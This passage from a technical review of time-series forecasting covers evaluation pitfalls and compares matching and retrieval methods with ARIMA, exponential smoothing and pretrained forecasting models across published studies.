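Preparing the data can also leak future values into training. A seven-day moving average centred on the last day of training includes three days from the test period, and a seasonal pattern estimated from the whole record may also include test data. Hewamalage and colleagues advise splitting the data before any smoothing, decomposition or normalisation. Subtracting one overall mean and dividing by one overall spread is harmless for a plain nearest-neighbour search in a single series, because it changes every distance by the same factor and leaves the matches unchanged. Adjusting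 each window by its own mean and spread is safe for any method.

Pretrained models are harder to test fairly, because their training data may include the test series. *fev-bench* (2025) distinguishes between models trained on the earlier part of a series and models trained on the test values themselves. Training on the test values invalidates the test, but training on only the earlier part is fairly harmless in a comparison with a matching method, since the matching method searches that part too.

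*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark in which some of the models had already been trained on three of the test data sets. It reports that those models had an advantage in MSE of 47% to 184% on these data sets, compared with 0.3% to 14% on the others. The larger figures presumably show how much higher the other models' errors were, since one error can't be 184% lower than another. The safest test uses data recorded after the model's release, but collecting enough can take months.

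### Weak rivals

A method can also look good because it was compared only with methods unsuited to the series. A common example is an ARIMA model without seasonal terms. If the model multiplies the latest departure from the mean by 0.9 at each hourly step, only about 8% of that departure (0.9²⁴) remains after 24 hours. The forecast is then almost a flat line, and nearly any method that copies a past daily cycle will be more accurate. Hewamalage and colleagues report regularly seeing such comparisons at leading machine learning conferences, even in papers that won awards.

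A neural network with a lookback shorter than the cycle has a similar handicap. On ETTm1, where a day is 96 steps, six networks forecasting the next day had an average MSE of 0.332 with a lookback of 96 steps and 0.834 with a lookback of 12. Copying the previous day scored 0.427, which is 29% worse than the networks with the longer lookback and 49% better than the networks with the shorter one. Cakiroglu and colleagues chose 12 steps as a stress test, but a reader who saw only that result could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

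The test should always include the seasonal naive forecast, because it shows how much of the accuracy comes from the calendar alone. A MAPE of 2% may be excellent for one series and poor for another. If the seasonal naive forecast also reaches 2%, searching for similar periods has not improved accuracy.

MASE builds in this comparison by dividing a forecast's mean absolute error by that of the seasonal naive forecast. Some software instead divides by the error of repeating the latest value, which *Evaluating forecast accuracy* recommends only for non-seasonal series. Suppose a forecast's mean absolute error is 0.6 gigawatts, and demand changes by an average of 0.5 gigawatts from one hour to the next and 0.8 from one week to the next. Dividing by the hourly change gives a MASE of 1.2, while dividing by the weekly change gives 0.75, so scores with different divisors aren't comparable.

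The seasonal naive forecast still needs to be run on the test data when MASE is reported, because MASE divides a method's test error by the naive forecast's training error. If the naive forecast's average error was 1.6 gigawatts in training but rises to 2.5 after a sudden change in demand, a method with a test error of 2.0 has a MASE of 1.25. The method then looks worse than the naive forecast, although its error on the same days is 20% smaller.

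### How the error measure changes the ranking

Suppose that the five closest matches for an electricity price were followed by prices of 40, 42, 44, 46 and 128 euros. Their median is 44 and their mean is 60. If the next price is equally likely to be any of the five, the expected errors are:

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 44 | 18.4 | 1,416 |
| Mean, 60 | 27.2 | 1,160 |

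The median of the matches is better on absolute error, and their mean is better on squared error. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) argues that forecasters therefore need to know how users will judge their forecasts. A comparison is unfair if it uses only one of these measures to test a network that learned to minimise absolute errors against rivals that learned to minimise squared errors.

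Rankings also change in practice. The table compares a copy of the last cycle with the average of six networks that had a lookback of 12 steps.

| Data set and horizon | MSE, networks | MSE, copy | MAE, networks | MAE, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2, 96 steps | 0.359 | 0.391 | 0.387 | 0.380 |
| ETTm2, 96 steps | 0.228 | 0.264 | 0.307 | 0.301 |
| Weather, 336 steps | 0.326 | 0.383 | 0.335 | 0.331 |

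In all three cases the networks have a lower MSE and the copy has a slightly lower MAE, which suggests that the copy makes more large errors. Where the copy has a clearly lower MSE, it also has a lower MAE.

A company that cares about peaks can choose the wrong method if it compares methods by MAPE. An error of 2 gigawatts counts as 10% when demand is 20 gigawatts but as 20% at night when demand is 10. A method that forecasts quiet nights well can therefore score better than one that forecasts the evening peak well.

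Judging forecasts only on the most extreme days causes a different bias. If a utility picks the ten days with the highest demand after the year is over, even a good forecast will usually have been too low on them, because days with unexpectedly high demand are more likely to be picked. The utility can avoid this by choosing the days using information available beforehand, such as a forecast of severe cold.

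## Accuracy against ARIMA and exponential smoothing

If a seasonal series follows a fixed linear rule, a model that has learned the rule should forecast it better than a copy. The simplest seasonal ARIMA model, with values measured from their mean, is

y(t) = φ × y(t − L) + e(t)

where φ is a weight between 0 and 1 and e(t) is independent noise with variance s². A forecaster who knows φ predicts φ × y(t − L) and misses only by the noise, so the expected squared error is s². A copy predicts y(t − L), and its error is

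e(t) − (1 − φ) × y(t − L)

The variance V of the series satisfies V = φ²V + s², so V = s²/(1 − φ²). The noise is independent of the earlier value, so the copy's expected squared error is

s² + (1 − φ)² × s²/(1 − φ²) = 2s²/(1 + φ)

At φ = 0.9 the copy's squared error is 1.05s², so copying loses very little. At φ = 0 it is 2s², because last cycle's value doesn't help predict this one and copying it only adds noise. The loss grows further ahead. The best forecast j cycles ahead is φʲ times the latest value, and the copy's squared error is 2/(1 + φʲ) times that forecast's.

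In practice the forecaster has to estimate the weights, and fitting p weights to n observations raises the model's expected squared error to roughly s²(1 + p/n). Copying then has the lower expected error if n/p is below (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

| φ | Copy's extra squared error, one cycle ahead | Two cycles ahead | Copying wins below this many observations per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
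| 0.5 | 33% | 60% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 22% | 9 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 10% | 19 |
| 0.95 | 3% | 5% | 39 |

At φ = 0.9, a model with four weights needs about 76 observations, or more than six years of monthly data, before it beats a copy.

Averaging several cycles or matches reduces the copied noise and narrows the gap. On the Bracknell feeders described earlier, a plain four-week average had a MAPE only 7% higher than that of the best autoregression. But when the rule is linear and the record is long, a search for matches can at best approach the forecast that the right model gives directly.

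A search for similar past periods can do better if the series doesn't follow a linear rule. Air conditioning, for example, raises electricity demand only above a certain temperature. An ARIMA model uses the same weights on hot days and mild ones, whereas a search can find earlier hot spells and reuse what followed them. A search can also do better when the shape of the cycle changes during the year, because in November it can use last winter's curves.

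ARIMA can also do worse because the forecaster chose the wrong model. A program usually has to use the data to pick the model's orders, which are the numbers of past values and past errors it uses.

### Simulated series with a known rule

Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, compared forecasting methods on series they generated themselves, so they knew the rule behind each one. They generated 200 series for each combination of nine processes and four record lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 steps), then forecast the next 12 steps. The methods included the seasonal naive forecast; AutoARIMA and AutoETS, two programs that automatically choose the form of an ARIMA or exponential smoothing model; and TimesFM-3, a pretrained model with 330 million weights that Google released on 31 August 2026.

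Choosing the orders reduced accuracy when data were scarce. On three non-seasonal ARIMA processes with 24 observations, AutoARIMA's error was 10% to 14% higher than that of a model that was given the true orders and estimated only the weights.

Two of the nine processes have a seasonal cycle of 12 steps, as in monthly data. One is a seasonal ARIMA process, in which each month's change from a year earlier is on average half the same month's change the year before, and disturbances carry over to the next month with a weight of 0.6. The other follows the equations of exponential smoothing, with a slow trend and a seasonal pattern that gradually changes. The table gives the average MASE.

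| Process | Months of data | Seasonal naive | AutoARIMA | AutoETS | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal ARIMA | 24 | 1.03 | 2.28 | 3.60 | 1.32 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 48 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.72 | 1.30 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 96 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 2.41 | 1.12 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 200 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| Exponential smoothing | 24 | 1.14 | 1.57 | 3.03 | 1.15 |
| Exponential smoothing | 48 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
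| Exponential smoothing | 96 | 1.08 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Exponential smoothing | 200 | 1.04 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On the seasonal ARIMA process, a calculation like the one above suggests that the right model's average absolute error over 12 months should be about 16% below the copy's. The copy's error is the whole change from a year earlier, which has a variance of 1/((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 2.08 times the noise variance. A model with the correct weights predicts a change half as large as last year's. This reduces the error variance to 1/(1 − 0.6²) = 1.56 times the noise variance, and to less than that in the first few months.

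AutoARIMA's error was 16% lower than the copy's with 200 months of data, 12% lower with 96 months and 1% lower with 48. With 24 months, it was more than twice the copy's.

The programs failed at 24 months because two cycles were too few for them to fit a seasonal model. AutoARIMA never chose a seasonal model, and AutoETS chose one for 8.5% of the series from the seasonal ARIMA process and for none from the exponential smoothing process. As a result, AutoETS had 2.7 times the copy's error on the exponential smoothing series. The ratios were similar, at 1.9 to 2.3, when Ebrahim and colleagues varied the processes' settings and added outliers and extreme noise.

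AutoETS's score of 2.41 with 96 months is a software fault. Another program for the same method scored 1.04 on those series.

The seasonal naive forecast has an advantage in this comparison because it was given the true period. In another version, the classical methods could use a 12-month cycle only if a statistical test found one, and that test needs at least three cycles. With 24 months of data, too few for the test, the seasonal naive forecast repeated the latest value, and its MASE on the seasonal ARIMA process rose from 1.09 to 4.26. A forecaster knows the period of monthly sales data but may not know it for readings from an unfamiliar machine.

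TimesFM-3 was not given the period in any version. It was less accurate than the copy on the seasonal ARIMA process at every length, and AutoARIMA beat it there by 21% to 24% with at least four cycles of data. But it never failed badly. Across all nine processes and four lengths, its error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method. AutoARIMA's worst ratio was 2.22, or 1.62 without the two-cycle cases. The seasonal naive forecast's worst ratio was 5.65, but that was on a growth curve with no season, where it again just repeated the latest value.

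TimesFM-3 was less reliable over longer horizons. Excluding the growth curves, its worst ratio in steps 25 to 48 was 1.80, compared with 1.41 for AutoARIMA. On growth curves that had already levelled off near 200, TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by step 48. Its MASE was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for AutoARIMA and 1.11 for repeating the latest value.

Past values also gave a better forecast range than AutoARIMA on a process representing a product that sells in only 30% of periods, at random. Every earlier period is therefore an equally good match. Ebrahim and colleagues took percentiles directly from the record and scored them with the pinball loss, which penalises percentiles that lie far from the outcome. These percentiles scored 0.28 to 0.31, depending on the length of the record, compared with 0.34 to 0.38 for AutoARIMA. AutoARIMA's bell-shaped ranges gave some probability to negative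 sales, which never appear in the record.

### Real monthly series

The copy does much worse on real monthly data. Ebrahim and colleagues drew 1,000 series from the M4 competition, a 2018 contest to forecast 100,000 series, and predicted the 18 months the contest scored. The table gives the MASE when each method could use only the latest part of the record.

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Full record |
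|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.18 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| AutoETS | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

AutoARIMA beats a copy of last year by 10% even with two cycles of data. The main reason is probably trend, which was stronger in the M4 series than in the simulated ones. The copy leaves out a year's growth, and over an 18-month horizon it leaves out two years' growth in the last six months.

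Naive 2's result in the same test supports this explanation. This simple forecast, one of the contest's official benchmarks, removes an average seasonal pattern, repeats the latest value and puts the pattern back, so it uses the current level. It scored 1.09 with the full record, closing more than half of the gap between the copy and AutoARIMA. The unadjusted copy therefore poorly represents matching methods that adjust for level.

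All 1,000 series had at least ten years of training data, so they may not represent products or services whose records go back only two years. The pretrained models may also have been trained on M4 data.

To avoid that problem, Ebrahim and colleagues also forecast 101 monthly economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the period covered by TimesFM-3's documented real-world training data. AutoARIMA had the lowest average MASE, at 0.54, but the difference from TimesFM-3, at 0.61, was not statistically significant. TimesFM-3 clearly beat only the seasonal naive forecast. Trends dominate most of these series, so they are a hard test for a method that copies past values without adjustment.

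The copy is still by far the fastest method. On seasonal series of 96 months, it took 2.8 milliseconds per series on one processor core, compared with 107 for AutoETS and 2,370 for AutoARIMA. At those rates, a million series would take 47 minutes with the copy and 27 days with AutoARIMA.

### Electricity demand in 35 countries

The fullest comparison of adjusted matches with statistical models is by Dudek and Pełka (2021), who forecast monthly electricity demand in 35 European countries for all 12 months of 2014. The longest records began in 1991, but 12 countries had only five years of data, including the test year.

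Dudek and Pełka used automatic selection for ARIMA and exponential smoothing. They chose the settings for the matching methods and neural networks by cross-validation, separately for each country. They trained the networks 100 times and averaged the errors.

| Method | Median percentage error | MAPE | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN, equal weights | 3.11% | 5.19% | 386 |
| k-NN, weighted by distance | 2.89% | 4.99% | 369 |
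| Kernel matching | 2.84% | 5.00% | 352 |
| Kernel matching, level and spread from exponential smoothing | 2.68% | 4.37% | 321 |
| Exponential smoothing | 3.50% | 5.05% | 375 |
| ARIMA | 3.32% | 5.65% | 463 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 2.97% | 5.27% | 379 |
| LSTM network | 3.73% | 6.11% | 432 |

Dudek and Pełka conclude that even their basic matching methods outperform the rivals. Plain k-NN did beat ARIMA on all three measures, but it beat exponential smoothing only on median error, with a higher MAPE and root mean squared error.

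The measures rank the two methods differently because k-NN was usually closer than exponential smoothing but occasionally much further off. The standard deviation of its percentage errors was 10.8 points, compared with 8.0 for exponential smoothing and 13.6 for ARIMA. A utility that can absorb small errors but not large ones would have preferred exponential smoothing to plain k-NN. When the matches were weighted by distance, k-NN beat exponential smoothing on all three measures, though by only 0.06 points of MAPE.

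Differences this small could easily come from a single country. Plain k-NN's MAPE is 0.14 points higher than exponential smoothing's, and an error 5 points larger in one of the 35 countries would produce that gap. Montenegro, whose 2013 data are faulty, added at least 0.7 points to every method's average.

The best hybrid, kernel matching with exponential smoothing, has a more convincing lead. Compared with exponential smoothing alone, it reduced MAPE by 13%, root mean squared error by 14% and median error by 23%. The other four matching methods reached MAPEs of 4.38% to 4.58% when they took the level and spread from exponential smoothing, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice of weights.

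Combining a multilayer perceptron with exponential smoothing in the same way gave 4.80%, which suggests that both parts of the hybrid helped. Forecasting the level separately improved the network, and using matches for the shape improved the result further.

Dudek and Pełka say matching succeeds partly because it can use distant years. Another advantage is that an unusual year has little influence unless it resembles the present, whereas in ARIMA it affects the weights used in every forecast.

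The study tests only one year, so the 35 results are less independent than they look. A mild winter in 2014, for example, would have lowered demand in many countries at once and favoured whichever method tended to forecast low. The study also doesn't include a seasonal naive forecast for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from the search.

### Retail sales and milk production

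Tajmouati and colleagues (2021) compared their k-NN method with seasonal ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Holt–Winters, a form of exponential smoothing that includes trend and seasonality. They used the US retail and British milk series described earlier, with test periods from about 2011 to 2020 for retail sales and 2009 to 2020 for milk. They tested each horizon from one to ten months. The table gives the MAPE for some of these horizons and the average over all ten.

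| Series | Months ahead | k-NN | Seasonal ARIMA | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 1 | 1.31% | 1.30% | 1.37% |
| Retail | 3 | 1.61% | 1.42% | 1.42% |
| Retail | 7 | 1.29% | 1.54% | 1.40% |
| Retail | 10 | 1.51% | 1.68% | 1.57% |
| Retail | Average of 1 to 10 | 1.48% | 1.51% | 1.46% |
| Milk | 1 | 1.28% | 1.35% | 1.35% |
| Milk | 5 | 2.00% | 2.64% | 2.46% |
| Milk | 8 | 2.58% | 2.96% | 2.48% |
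| Milk | 10 | 3.07% | 3.38% | 3.09% |
| Milk | Average of 1 to 10 | 2.14% | 2.48% | 2.28% |

The three methods were about equally accurate for retail sales. k-NN was best at four of the ten lengths, seasonal ARIMA at four and exponential smoothing at two. For milk, k-NN was the most accurate at every length except eight months. Its average error was 6% below that of exponential smoothing and 14% below that of seasonal ARIMA.

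However, k-NN had an unfair advantage because its settings were the ones that did best on the test periods, while the rival programs chose their models from the training data alone. k-NN might therefore lose on the retail data in a fair test. The milk result is stronger because k-NN also won at one month ahead, where there were 124 test periods and a win was less likely to be due to chance.

Tajmouati and colleagues point out that an earlier comparison of machine learning methods, by Ahmed and colleagues (2010), included k-NN but tested only forecasts one step ahead.

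### Short bank records

Two years of monthly data are hardly enough for a seasonal model, but a bank has many thousands of such records and can search all of them. In *Forecasting financial short time series*, Alonso, Simon de Blas and colleagues (2018) used 32,479 series from customers of the bank BBVA. Each series recorded one account's monthly totals for one type of transaction, such as pay or utility bills. They used 24 months of data to forecast the 25th, July 2015.

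They tried matching in two ways. In the first, they searched a customer's own record for months similar to the latest one and took a kernel-weighted average of the values that followed. In the second, they compared a customer's latest 12 months with 12-month stretches from other customers' records of the same transaction type. They then adjusted for level and spread and averaged the months that followed the 100 closest stretches.

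The table gives the absolute errors for the roughly 10,900 series with regular transactions. A quarter of the errors are below the lower quartile, and a quarter are above the upper quartile.

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the customer's record | 29.0 | 103.3 | 265.7 |
| Autoregression | 20.0 | 93.4 | 248.0 |
| Exponential smoothing, best of four forms | 3.1 | 52.5 | 256.6 |
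| Matches from the customer's own record | 9.1 | 49.8 | 206.0 |
| Matches from other customers | 9.3 | 55.8 | 218.3 |

Both kinds of matching clearly beat the autoregression, but the table shows mixed results against exponential smoothing. Exponential smoothing had a 6% lower median error than matches from other customers and by far the lowest errors on the easiest series. Many of these are probably fixed payments, such as loan instalments, which can be forecast almost exactly by repeating a steady level. Matching did better on the difficult series, where its upper-quartile error was 15% to 20% lower. Alonso and colleagues nevertheless conclude that searching across customers is more accurate than exponential smoothing.

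Searching other customers' records gave no advantage over searching the customer's own 24 months. All the forecasts are for the same July, so a holiday bonus or a change in energy prices that month could have affected thousands of series in the same way. Alonso and colleagues also didn't test the obvious alternative of copying July 2014.

### Using a match only when it is very close

*Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models* (Pawlikowski and Chorowska, 2018) describes the entry that came third in the M4 competition. The entry used matches for some series, but for most it averaged forecasts from ARIMA, exponential smoothing and other standard statistical models, giving more weight to the models that had done well on each series.

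For hourly and daily data, the entry also searches for matches. The matching window is twice the forecast horizon, or 96 hours for hourly data and 28 days for daily data. The program calculates the window's correlation with every stretch of the same length in every series of the same frequency. If the highest correlation exceeds a threshold, the adjusted continuation of that single match replaces the combined forecast.

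Pawlikowski and Chorowska chose the thresholds on a held-back part of the data:

| Data | Correlation required | Share of series forecast from a match | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 0.995 | 40% | Clear gain on held-back data |
| Daily | 0.99 | 33% | Clear gain on held-back data |
| Monthly | 0.995 | 10% | sMAPE fell from 12.747% to 12.624% on the test data |
| Quarterly, weekly, yearly | – | – | No gain |

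They tried monthly and quarterly data only after the contest had ended. On the monthly data, matching lowered the overall error by only 0.123 points, but this gain came from a tenth of the series, where the error fell by an average of about 1.2 points. This is good evidence for matching, since the rival was a strong combination of models rather than a single ARIMA model.

The gain for daily data is surprising because Pawlikowski and Chorowska judged about 90% of the daily series so close to random that they forecast them by repeating the latest value. Part of the gain may come from near-duplicate series in the collection. The search covers all series regardless of their dates, so if two series record nearly the same quantity and one ends later, its later values may reveal the other's future.

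The lack of any gain for yearly data fits the theory. Yearly series have no seasonal cycle to match, and a high correlation between two short stretches of yearly data may mean only that both are rising.

### Rivers and sunlight

Svensson (2016) compared analogue forecasts of British river flows with persistence forecasts, which assume that the latest month's departure from the seasonal norm will continue. She called a forecast usable if its correlation with the observed flows was at least 0.23 and statistically significant. One month ahead, persistence was usable for 78% of combinations of station and calendar month, compared with 70% for the better of two analogue methods. For the next three months together, the figures were 66% and 59%.

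In this test, persistence is equivalent to a simple ARIMA model, an autoregression on the latest month. The autoregression multiplies that month's departure by a weight, and multiplying every forecast by the same positive number doesn't change the forecasts' correlation with the outcome. Svensson's result therefore means that one fitted weight per calendar month would have beaten a search through about 50 years of flows.

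Choosing the best method for each station and month raised the usable share to 81% for one-month forecasts and 70% for three-month forecasts. Some of that increase is probably luck, because Svensson chose the methods using the same correlations she then counted. Longer records would improve the analogue forecasts. On the Thames, whose record begins in 1883, their accuracy improved until the record reached about 60 years and then changed little.

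Solar power needs much shorter forecasts. In *Very Short Term Time-Series Forecasting of Solar Irradiance Without Exogenous Inputs*, Hans and Klages (2018) predicted sunlight in 15-minute steps up to three hours ahead. They took data from three sources in three seasons each, training on up to two months and testing on one week. They fitted more than 250,000 models and recommend nearest neighbours over ARIMA.

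The nearest-neighbour search may have done well because sunlight changes nonlinearly. Clear and completely overcast skies tend to stay that way, while broken cloud makes the light jump up and down, and a search can treat these situations separately. But Hans and Klages tried about five times as many nearest-neighbour structures as ARIMA ones, which gave the nearest-neighbour models more chances to do well by luck.

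They also recommend dividing the sunlight at the ground by the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, which astronomers can calculate exactly. This removes the daily and yearly cycles without estimating them. Even the plain persistence forecast improved in all nine test weeks when it repeated this ratio instead of the sunlight.

### Results side by side

The margin is the percentage by which the winner's error was lower, unless the table says otherwise.

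| Data | Study | Method based on past periods | Rival | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated seasonal ARIMA, 24 months | Ebrahim and colleagues, 2026 | Seasonal naive | AutoARIMA | Seasonal naive | 55% |
| Simulated seasonal ARIMA, 200 months | Ebrahim and colleagues, 2026 | Seasonal naive | AutoARIMA | AutoARIMA | 16% |
| M4 monthly, last 24 months | Ebrahim and colleagues, 2026 | Seasonal naive | AutoARIMA | AutoARIMA | 10% |
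| M4 monthly, full record | Ebrahim and colleagues, 2026 | Seasonal naive | AutoARIMA | AutoARIMA | 28% |
| Electricity, 35 countries, 2014 | Dudek and Pełka, 2021 | Plain k-NN | ARIMA | k-NN | 8% (MAPE) |
| Electricity, 35 countries, 2014 | Dudek and Pełka, 2021 | Plain k-NN | Exponential smoothing | Depends on the measure | k-NN by 11% (median), rival by 3% (MAPE) |
| Electricity, 35 countries, 2014 | Dudek and Pełka, 2021 | Kernel matching with exponential smoothing | Exponential smoothing | Hybrid | 13% (MAPE) |
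| US retail sales, 2011–2020 | Tajmouati and colleagues, 2021 | k-NN, tuned on the test data | Exponential smoothing | Exponential smoothing | 1% |
| British milk, 2009–2020 | Tajmouati and colleagues, 2021 | k-NN, tuned on the test data | Exponential smoothing | k-NN | 6% |
| Bank accounts, July 2015 | Alonso and colleagues, 2018 | Matches from the same account | Exponential smoothing | Matches | 5% (median) |
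| Bank accounts, July 2015 | Alonso and colleagues, 2018 | Matches from other accounts | Exponential smoothing | Exponential smoothing | 6% (median) |
| M4 monthly | Pawlikowski and Chorowska, 2018 | Very close matches for 10% of series | Combination of statistical models | Matches | 1% over all series |
| Local electricity demand, 2015 | Haben and colleagues, 2018 | Four-week average | Autoregression | Autoregression | 7% |
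| British river flow, one month ahead | Svensson, 2016 | Analogues | Persistence | Persistence | Usable in 78% of cases against 70% |
| Sunlight, up to 3 hours ahead | Hans and Klages, 2018 | k-NN | ARIMA | k-NN | Recommended after testing on nine data sets |

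## Giving matched past periods to a neural forecaster

A trained neural forecaster has only its lookback and its weights to predict from. In hourly data, a lookback of 96 steps leaves out the same day last week and any similar cold spell from two winters ago. The weights mostly reflect common patterns, because those make up most of the training error. *Predicting the Future by Retrieving the Past* (Du, Han and Guo, 2026) gives an example from household electricity use. In one week of 2018 and one week of 2019, the daily peaks fell for three days and then stayed high for four. A network forecasting from the third day of the 2019 week cannot look up how the 2018 week ended.

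*Retrieval* means finding earlier stretches of the record and passing them to the forecasting model as extra input. As with simpler methods, the calendar or a numerical search can determine which stretches to use.

### Daily and weekly segments

ST-ResNet, a 2017 network that forecasts how many people enter and leave each district of a city, uses past periods chosen by the calendar. It has separate inputs for the last few time steps, the same time on previous days and the same time in previous weeks. Each input passes through its own layers, and the network then combines the three results. It learns how much weight to give each one in each district, much as a regression on seasonal lags does.

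CycleNet (2024) learns a repeating cycle together with the network's weights. For a weekly cycle in hourly data, it stores 168 values, one for each hour of the week. To make a forecast, it subtracts the stored cycle from the lookback, predicts what remains and adds the cycle back. This lets even a network with a one-day lookback reproduce the difference between Friday and Saturday. But the stored week is the same in January and July, and it doesn't record individual cold spells.

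A search of the past record can find that cold spell. *Stationarity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (Zhou, Schöner and colleagues, 2026) compares CycleNet with RAFT, a network that searches the record, giving both a lookback of 720 steps. RAFT had the lower MSE on six of eight datasets, by 1% to 6%. CycleNet did better on the other two, which cover electricity transformer data (ETTh2) and exchange rates.

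### How RAFT works

Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting*, built RAFT by adding a nearest-neighbour search to a linear predictor, one of the simplest neural forecasters. The matching window is the whole lookback, usually 720 steps. RAFT makes a forecast as follows:

1. Subtract the last value of the lookback from the whole lookback. Treat every earlier stretch in the training data in the same way, and remove the offset from the values that followed as well.
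2. Calculate the correlation between the lookback and each earlier stretch.
3. Keep the m stretches with the highest correlations. The candidates for m are 1, 5, 10 and 20, and a held-back part of the data decides between them.
4. Average the values that followed, giving each match a weight proportional to exp(r/T), where r is its correlation and T is a temperature of 0.1.
5. Repeat the search on two coarser versions of the data, made by averaging every two values and every four values.
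6. Pass each of the three averages through its own linear layer to get H values, and add up the results.
7. Join this sum to the lookback, pass both through a final linear layer and add the last value back.

The weighting in step 4 is called softmax. If three matches have correlations of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, their weights are 59%, 36% and 5%. At a temperature of 0.01, the best match would get 99%, and at 10 the weights would be almost equal. Both extremes did worse on the transformer series ETTh1, where the MSE was 0.367 at the chosen temperature, 0.383 at 0.01 and 0.381 at 10.

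RAFT adjusts its matches for level but not for spread, so a match may have swings twice as large as those in the present data. The linear layers can shrink the match's swings, but they apply the same factors to every forecast.

### What RAFT's results show

Han and colleagues tested RAFT on ten datasets, covering electricity, traffic, weather, solar power, influenza, exchange rates and four versions of the transformer data. RAFT's average win ratio against nine other networks was 86%. Its MSE, averaged over four horizons, was the lowest on six of the ten datasets. Its MSE was clearly higher than PatchTST's on influenza (2.097 against 1.480) and clearly higher than that of the linear network DLinear on exchange rates (0.441 against 0.297).

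Han and colleagues removed parts of the method to test whether the search was responsible for the wins, which a win ratio doesn't show. The table gives the MSE at a horizon of 96 steps for six of the eight datasets in this test.

| Version | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Electricity | Exchange | Traffic | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.367 | 0.302 | 0.133 | 0.091 | 0.378 | 0.165 |
| Search at one resolution only | 0.369 | 0.303 | 0.133 | 0.088 | 0.379 | 0.168 |
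| Earlier stretches chosen at random | 0.382 | 0.305 | 0.150 | 0.092 | 0.413 | 0.188 |
| No earlier stretches | 0.379 | 0.306 | 0.143 | 0.089 | 0.410 | 0.182 |

The search lowered the error by 1% to 9% on seven of the eight datasets and raised it by 2% on exchange rates. Random stretches gave no real gain, so the benefit comes from choosing good matches. The coarser versions of the data added almost nothing.

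The bottom row also weakens the headline result, because the linear predictor beat all nine rivals on five of the eight datasets without any search. Much of RAFT's lead must therefore come from something else, most likely its long lookback. Han and colleagues took some of the rivals' results from earlier papers, and Zhou and colleagues later tested every network with a 720-step lookback. The next table compares the two tests by MSE averaged over four horizons.

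| Test | Method | ETTh1 | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | RAFT | 0.420 | 0.160 | 0.402 |
| | DLinear | 0.461 | 0.225 | 0.625 |
| | PatchTST | 0.516 | 0.216 | 0.529 |
| All with 720 steps | RAFT | 0.418 | 0.156 | 0.401 |
| | DLinear | 0.521 | 0.155 | 0.405 |
| | PatchTST | 0.635 | 0.162 | 0.397 |

RAFT's large lead on electricity and traffic disappears when lookbacks are equal. A lookback of 720 hours already contains four full weeks, so a search has less to add. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested retrieval with much shorter lookbacks and likewise found that its benefit depends mainly on how the lookback compares with the seasonal period.

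Searching helps more when a pattern is rare. Han and colleagues generated series with a trend and a season, then inserted 200-step patterns that each occurred one, two or four times in the training data. When the patterns were random walks, the search lowered the MSE by 31% after one earlier occurrence and by 16% after four, and RAFT beat the four other networks however often the pattern had occurred. When the patterns followed an autoregressive rule, which a network can learn, the reductions were only 15% and 9%, and RAFT beat all four networks only on patterns that had occurred once. This test favours retrieval because the same pattern returns each time, whereas real heat waves and strikes vary more.

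Searching takes little time at this scale. On ETTm1, with about 34,000 training windows, finding all the matches in advance took 42 seconds. Checking only every eighth starting point cut this to 5 seconds. The shortcut did no harm on these 15-minute data, but on the hourly ETTh1 data it raised the MSE from 0.367 to 0.383, slightly worse than with no search. This is probably in part because most forecasts then had no match starting at the right hour of the day.

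### Adding matches to a pretrained model's input

A pretrained model can use matches without further training. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) recommends retrieval especially when users have data from their own field but changing the model's weights is costly or risky.

The simplest method is to put the match in front of the lookback. Tire, Taga and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Time Series Forecasting*, a different paper with the same title as Han's, call their version RAF. It searches other series from the same dataset for the closest match, comparing numerical summaries of each stretch that the pretrained model Chronos produces. It then standardises the match and the lookback separately, shifts the match so that the two join without a jump, and gives the model

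matched stretch, values that followed it, current lookback

in that order. If the model detects that the first and third parts are alike, it can continue the third in the way the second continued the first.

Small models may be unable to use matched past periods. Tire and colleagues tested three Chronos models on artificial series built from two sine waves, scrambled so that 30 values alone were not enough to predict the next 30. They placed a complete copy of the series, including the correct continuation, before the lookback. The two larger models gave accurate forecasts, but the smallest still failed.

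On 11 real datasets, RAF lowered MASE by 6% on average for the small model and by 9% for the largest of the three models. The largest model's greater improvement came from lookbacks of 50 to 150 values, where its error fell by 12% and the small model's by 5%. With lookbacks of 10 to 21 values, the small model improved slightly more (7.5% against 5.6%). All these lookbacks are short, so the results are most relevant to series with little recent history.

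Tire and colleagues also tried RAF with other methods on eight of the datasets:

| Method | Type | Change in MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos Base | Pretrained | −12.4% |
| Lag-Llama | Pretrained | −6.4% |
| TimesFM | Pretrained | −4.8% |
| Moirai | Pretrained | −4.5% |
| LightGBM | Decision trees | +0.05% |
| ARIMA | Classical | +0.9% |
| DLinear | Linear network | +1.1% |

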